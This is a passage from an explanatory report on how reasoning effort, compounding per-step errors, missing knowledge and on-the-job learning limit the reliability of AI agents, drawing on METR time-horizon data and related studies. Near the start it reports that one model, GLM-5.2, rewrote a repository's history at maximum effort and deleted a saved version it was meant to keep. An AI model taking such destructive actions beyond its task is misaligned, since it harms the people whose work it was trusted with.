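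Turning deliberation off can be wasteful for the same reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, another version, solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls without deliberation but only 5.4 at low effort, because a little deliberation saved a lot of trial and error. Running without deliberation cost more than four times as much. Above low effort, the cost rose again. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, going from low effort to "xhigh" roughly doubled the number of calls and raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24, even though low effort had been enough to solve them.

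Extra activity can even make the result worse. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to clean up a code repository while preserving certain parts. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a saved version it should have kept.

More effort helped a great deal on some tasks. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents series of five tasks and counted how many they completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from an average of 3.40 at low effort to 5.00 at high effort, and from 1.25 to 4.90 in a harder version. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The gains came from fewer failed searches. Gemini's token use per solved task hardly changed, since finding the right tool sooner can offset the tokens used for extra thinking.

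Better models can also achieve more in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Time per task is therefore a poor guide to an agent's score, at least when comparing different models.

Choosing the right amount of effort for a task remains difficult. When Sun and colleagues let models pick their own setting from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. This rule did at least as well as always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the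 cost by 17%.

Part of that gain must come from the second attempt, because an agent fixed at the highest setting gets only one attempt. The rule also needs a verifier that reliably detects when the first attempt has failed. Terminal-Bench has automated tests for this, but a client who orders a bathroom design does not usually supply any.

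## Long sequences of simple steps and the errors that accumulate

Copying one invoice total into a spreadsheet is easy, but an agent that copies 500 and misreads one will produce accounts that don't balance. Such errors probably explain some of the failures of 2025, and deliberation has been a fairly good remedy for them.

### How small chances of error multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one step does not change the chances at the next. The probabilities then multiply:

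P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^n

With a per-step accuracy of 99%, the agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To find the length it completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length it completes four times out of five.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
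|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. But a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress appear to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is growing fast.

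### A running total with the plan supplied

The formula assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant and that agents never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how models actually behave. It is hard to tell whether a failure in an ordinary task comes from a bad plan, missing knowledge or a mistake in carrying out the plan, so the researchers gave the models the plan and the knowledge and tested only the execution.

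The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" stands for 40, "river" for −15 and "stone" for 62, the correct reports are 40, 25 and 87. A model that reports 40, 35 and 97 has made one mistake, in the second turn. Its third update is correct, because 35 plus 62 is 97, but it has still failed the task as a whole.

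The experiments used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, in several sizes and without deliberation. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have failed half its runs until turn 69. To fail half by turn 15, a model must average no better than about 95.5% per turn, well below Qwen3-32B's initial accuracy. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen during the task, and the turn-by-turn scores confirmed this.

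Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones. This is a little surprising, since most of the smaller models could also do a single step almost perfectly.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall over time because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. The amount of earlier text stayed about the same, so differences in accuracy had to come from the errors.

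Models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the beginning even when the history contained no errors, which points to an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further the more wrong answers the history contained. This tendency of a model to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context is called self-conditioning.

The likely cause is that much of a language model's training consists of predicting the most probable continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt.

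Making the model bigger solved the problem of long histories but not the problem of errors in them. Very large models without deliberation, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added them.

### What deliberation changed

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models were run as reasoning models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect, so training a model to reason seems to matter.

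Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue text in the same vein. The setup also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model starts each turn without it. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the model did not refer back to its earlier answers.

A further test is consistent with the second reason. A model without deliberation completed more steps before failing when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This worked because the model needed only the last total from the earlier turns to keep a running total. An AI doing bookkeeping couldn't discard old messages this way if it needed to know what a client agreed to last month.

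Telling models to recheck their previous total at every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Deliberation also helped when the model received many words at once and had to report only the final sum. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. The researchers then searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below applies the p^n formula to their results.

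| Model | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in implied per-step accuracy, but by a factor of 18 in the length of the list.

These results also bear on a dispute from 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, showed that reasoning models fail once a puzzle becomes long enough, and concluded that their reasoning was less real than it looked. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those experiments followed the correct plan for many steps before they made an error, so the fault was probably in the execution.

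Adding numbers is very different from paid work, because every step has one right answer and the model never has to decide what to do next. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reviewing failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household chores). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. The percentages are rough, because people can disagree about which step in such a run was the mistake.

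### METR's time horizon

Real tasks are not divided into countable steps, so researchers usually use time horizons instead. The best-known ones come from METR, a research nonprofit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

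The suite METR used until the autumn of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each agent then attempts every task several times. For every agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

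When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

The horizons have grown quickly. All rows of this table except the last come from estimates METR published when it enlarged its suite in early 2026. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

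| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

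From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, METR estimates a doubling time of about three months. The faster growth coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone does not show what caused it.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra also advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the tasks provide little evidence of where a strong agent's success drops off.

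For this reason, METR warns that its measurements with this suite are unreliable above 16 hours. It added the warning in May 2026, together with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A few tasks can also change a result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

The growth rate of the time horizons is better supported than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

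### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the p^n model again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

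P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also implies that any agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, the ratio of ln(0.5) to ln(0.8).

METR's figures show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons than a constant half-life would produce. On the older set of tasks, GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a ratio of 5.5. Opus 4.6's are about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about ten. With a constant half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would complete 80% of tasks that take nearly four hours.

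Some of this gap comes from METR's method. Strong agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and pushes the two horizons apart. Noise in the human times has the same effect. When METR corrected for the noise and tried several other curves, the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell to between five and six. METR regards these corrections as very uncertain, but none of them brings the ratio close to 3.1.

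Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the failure rate is probably not constant and falls as a task goes on. Agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the half-life model predicts, and worse on shorter ones. One standard way to describe this adds a single number K to the model:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^K)

With K = 1 this is the half-life model, and with K below 1 the failure rate declines. A ratio of 5.5 between the horizons corresponds to a K of about two thirds.

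*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival account that does not assume a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess opponent's rating, which helps predict who will win without counting moves. In its simplest form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is METR's curve with β = 1, and it makes the 50% time horizon exactly four times the 80% horizon. The formula fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does, so a success rate that falls with length is not in itself evidence that errors accumulate.

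The half-life model and METR's fitted curve differ most at the reliability an employer would expect. For Opus 4.6, the model implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, and the curve about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Failures that are not independent

The clearest evidence against independence comes from METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, an agent given six runs per task would succeed in all of them on only one task in 64. The outcome evidently depends more on how well the agent suits the task than on bad luck along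 the way.

Such differences make long tasks more feasible than average accuracy suggests. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of all tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, so p^n gives a success rate of 37% over 100 steps and less than 1% over 500. But the agent would complete 57% of the 100-step tasks and 50% of the 500-step tasks. Most of its failures would happen early, which also makes the failure rate appear to decline over time even if no agent gets better as it works.

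Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached a related conclusion from METR's data on 26 models. They call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong" and estimate each task's difficulty separately from its length. Difficulty rises with human time overall, but it hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant chance of error per minute would not produce this pattern. The freelance projects, where success did not fall with length at all, fit a constant error rate even less well.

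Agents also do better than p^n predicts because they can notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors before they do harm. Only one step in a thousand then causes lasting damage, and the length of task the agent can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. In programming, repair is part of the job. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

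How much repair helps depends on whether the agent notices the error and can undo it. Unlike a program crash, a misread wall on a floor plan produces no obvious sign of an error. Even when an agent notices that it has paid with the wrong card, it can't simply reverse the payment.

One error can also make others more likely, which breaks the assumption that steps are independent. This can happen through self-conditioning, or when an agent misunderstands the brief at the start and gets many later steps wrong as a result. Depending on the task, p^n can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

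### Voting through a million moves

Even without repair, a designer can make each step so reliable that errors almost never get through. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. An agent with a per-step accuracy of 99.8% would make about 350 moves before its chance of a perfect run fell below half.

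Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate request to a small, inexpensive model. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history, so old mistakes could not influence the model's answer. The system asked for the same move several times, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

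A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose each step has only one possible wrong answer, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win. If each vote is correct with probability p, the wrong answer wins with probability of about ((1 − p)/p)^3. At 99% accuracy, this is roughly one in a million, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. At 99.8%, it is less than one in a hundred million, and the chance of finishing rises above 99%.

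Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting on the running total, but it helped only slightly, probably because all the votes came from a model reading the same history, errors included. Voting removes accidental mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the majority answer will be wrong.

Few jobs suit this method as well as the Towers of Hanoi. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, one short line holds all the information needed for the next step, and a program can easily check whether two answers agree. Someone designing a bathroom has to work out the steps along the way, and two good designs are unlikely to match exactly. METR would also hesitate to count some very long jobs as long tasks. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on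 them in parallel. The puzzle's moves must be made in order, but it is just as easy to divide into small pieces.

### Horizons in late 2026

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which include much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

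Companies have also begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. This gap suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal, as well as its length.

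The writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue against the optimistic reading of METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. By his numbers, OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The benchmark side of this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Naam used estimates that other people had derived from Epoch AI's capabilities index rather than horizons METR had measured.

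Still, METR would expect a gap. Its older tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it had found that agents do worse on messier work. It also compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer with little background, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. And if OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours but reach 80% only at about 12 minutes, their 50% and 80% horizons are again roughly ten times apart, much as they were for Opus 4.6. A manager could give such an agent an afternoon's work with a roughly even chance that it would finish, but would still have to check jobs that take a person 15 minutes.

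## Knowledge that thinking longer cannot supply

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it does not know something. Some of the knowledge a bookkeeper needs, for example, is public, such as the sales tax rate in a small foreign country. Some is known only to people at the client's firm and has never been written down, such as the fact that the warehouse sends its March invoices in April. Some comes only with practice, such as a sense of which odd expense deserves a phone call.

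Thinking longer helps with some kinds of knowledge more than others. If a model learned the tax rate in training, thinking can help it recall the rate, but it cannot learn about the warehouse just by thinking. It will learn to spot odd expenses only if it retains something from one month's books to the next.

### False answers about people

Better reasoning did not automatically make models more reliable about facts. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It included PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers are public. Both new models gave false answers much more often than the older o1:

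| Model | Correct | False | No answer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions, which fits the other figures in the system card.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because small models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones, which fits this explanation but also means that most of the increase was in false answers. OpenAI added that it did not yet understand the cause. Because o1 and o3 are different models, comparing them cannot show how longer thinking affects either one.

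### Longer thinking on factual questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long each model thought. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions without access to search, and told most of the models to answer only when sure. To lengthen the thinking, they raised the effort setting or token budget on some models. With several open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

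Thinking longer hardly changed most models' accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but got about the same number of questions right. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained three to five percentage points between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved more clearly, but mainly because the smallest budgets had cut off its reasoning before it finished.

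False answers changed more than correct ones did. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with a single answer each, the share of false answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It helps to split this share into two factors:

share of false answers = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

On PersonQA, for example, o1 answered 63% of the questions and got 25% of those wrong, so it gave wrong answers to 16% of all the questions. o3 answered 92% and got 36% of those wrong, which is 33% of all the questions.

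In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the change came from the first factor. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. A few models, including Grok-3 mini, gave fewer false answers when they thought for longer. But in 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the correct one.

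One of gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought shows how longer reasoning can turn a guess into an answer. The model was asked when a scientific association had honored a certain researcher. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not open, and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appear earlier at high effort, on average 17% of the way through the reasoning instead of 46%. This is weaker evidence, because 17% of a much longer text can still be more words than 46% of a shorter one.

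### What deliberation can recall

Thinking longer can still help a model recall facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows that models store a good deal more than they can produce on demand. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated wrong answers caused by a fact the model never stored from those caused by a fact it stored but could not retrieve.

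To test storage, the researchers showed the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word that states the fact and asked it to continue, or asked a direct question after the same passage. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded without deliberation in more than half of its attempts. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, one question asks where Oasis first played and another asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

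GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested. Without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and with thinking they still failed to recall about 11 or 12%. The reasoning models in the study recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored, and some of those may be educated guesses or facts that the storage test missed. Thinking helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reverse the usual order.

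Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why deliberation helps models recall simple facts. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the deliberation of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% without deliberation to 26.2%. In 2022, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that printing dots before the answer gave almost no benefit. A plausible explanation for the difference is that models trained to reason have learned to use the additional tokens, whatever the words are. But the benefit was limited, and it began to shrink beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

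The second reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man when it was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning turned off, and it again answered correctly.

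This kind of recall can also fail because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of thought with a web search. On the second set of questions, chains without errors led to a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 32% for chains with at least one invented fact. Hard questions probably lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, which accounts for much of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question.

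These findings fit with those of Zhao and colleagues, who note that turning deliberation on can help even where extending it adds little. Models may also use deliberation poorly. Ma and Hewitt report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall slightly, by about one point for gpt-oss-20b, but did not help in mathematics. Training had apparently taught the models to reason well about mathematics but not about recalling facts, and the paper shows that reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning for recall.

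### The limit, and what a search tool changes

Facts that the model never stored are another matter. The earlier example of the unopened settings file showed that deliberation adds no evidence about what the file contains. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model and R the response it gives after any amount of thinking. With I for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

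I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

The response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model did before it began to think. If there are m possible answers, all equally likely to someone without specific evidence, it follows that

P(no correct answer) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

Suppose the question is a stranger's birthday, so m is 365, and the model has learned nothing about it. The formula then gives a failure rate of at least 88%. A blind guess actually fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but it holds however long the model thinks. Real questions often contain clues, as when a surname may hint at a nationality, but a client's price list, like a birthday, offers few such clues.

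Thinking longer can help when a tool brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. These results cover only one model, but Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 also gained a great deal from higher effort on web questions.

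A search tool can supply many of the public facts an agent lacks, as long as the agent identifies when it needs to look something up. But search finds only what somebody has written down.

### Experienced developers in their own code

Unwritten knowledge is difficult to test because anyone who builds a benchmark has to write down what the task requires. A randomized trial by METR provides some indirect evidence. It tested people who had AI assistance, so it did not directly measure how much an agent could have done alone, but those people knew their workplace extremely well.

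For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for that task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time on 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

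Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

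This gap between felt and measured speed is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them. It may also have contributed to the slowdown, since a developer who had noticed the lost time could have stopped using the tools.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have overused it.
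- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The evidence for the last of these is what developers reported. One compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another explained that the team knows what data its code must handle, so it knows to keep a certain line that makes the code compatible with older versions in an unusual case. The model lacks this information, and the developer found this kind of knowledge very hard to put into a prompt.

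The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew well, which also suggests that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. On unfamiliar tasks, some developers found AI very helpful, and one estimated that it had saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone changes the code. But the same pattern could appear simply because experts are very fast at familiar work. Becker and colleagues warn that they have too little data to determine how much any single cause contributed.

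In early results, autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, but they typically left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. Projects often put these requirements in writing, so unwritten knowledge can explain only part of what was missing.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August of that year with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

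| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any improvement because developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such a task would have shown a saving of 90%, so leaving it out lowers the average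 saving measured.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

METR concludes that the true speedup in early 2026 was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high estimate. Neither trial shows whether the AI had gained access to more of the unwritten knowledge. Tools can save time on a familiar project by being faster and making fewer mistakes, while the developer still supplies that knowledge.

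### Patel's case that models do not learn on the job

A human newcomer lacks this knowledge too, but only for a while. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June of that year that this is the main difference between AI models and employees. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and involve only language. He was more bothered that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, but he had no way to give a model that sort of feedback.

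He compares rewriting the prompt for a model that starts afresh each time to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. No set of notes, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker.

Patel admitted that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Automatic summaries of the session helped only partly. Anthropic's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He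 estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach their models tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves, and that if they were not, general human-level AI was not close.

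Patel accepted that for common tools such as Excel, teaching a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn separately, but he argued that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. His example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher thought it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replied that it would not be worth building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People are valuable because they learn such skills without a special training program.

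### Notes, fine-tuning and other limits

Part of Patel's description is undisputed. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers freeze these before release. They have good reason to, because training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026. People disagree about how much this freezing matters.

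One reply is that a model can rely on notes. An agent can keep files about a client, search them when needed and read them into its context window, which in some models holds one or two million tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects larger systems with more context to look much like a person who learns. His argument seems right for anything that fits in a sentence, such as the late warehouse invoices, but less convincing for a skill that nobody can put into words, as in the saxophone example. Epoch AI's test gave Patel some support, since Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of the group's graphic style and still produced a crowded chart.

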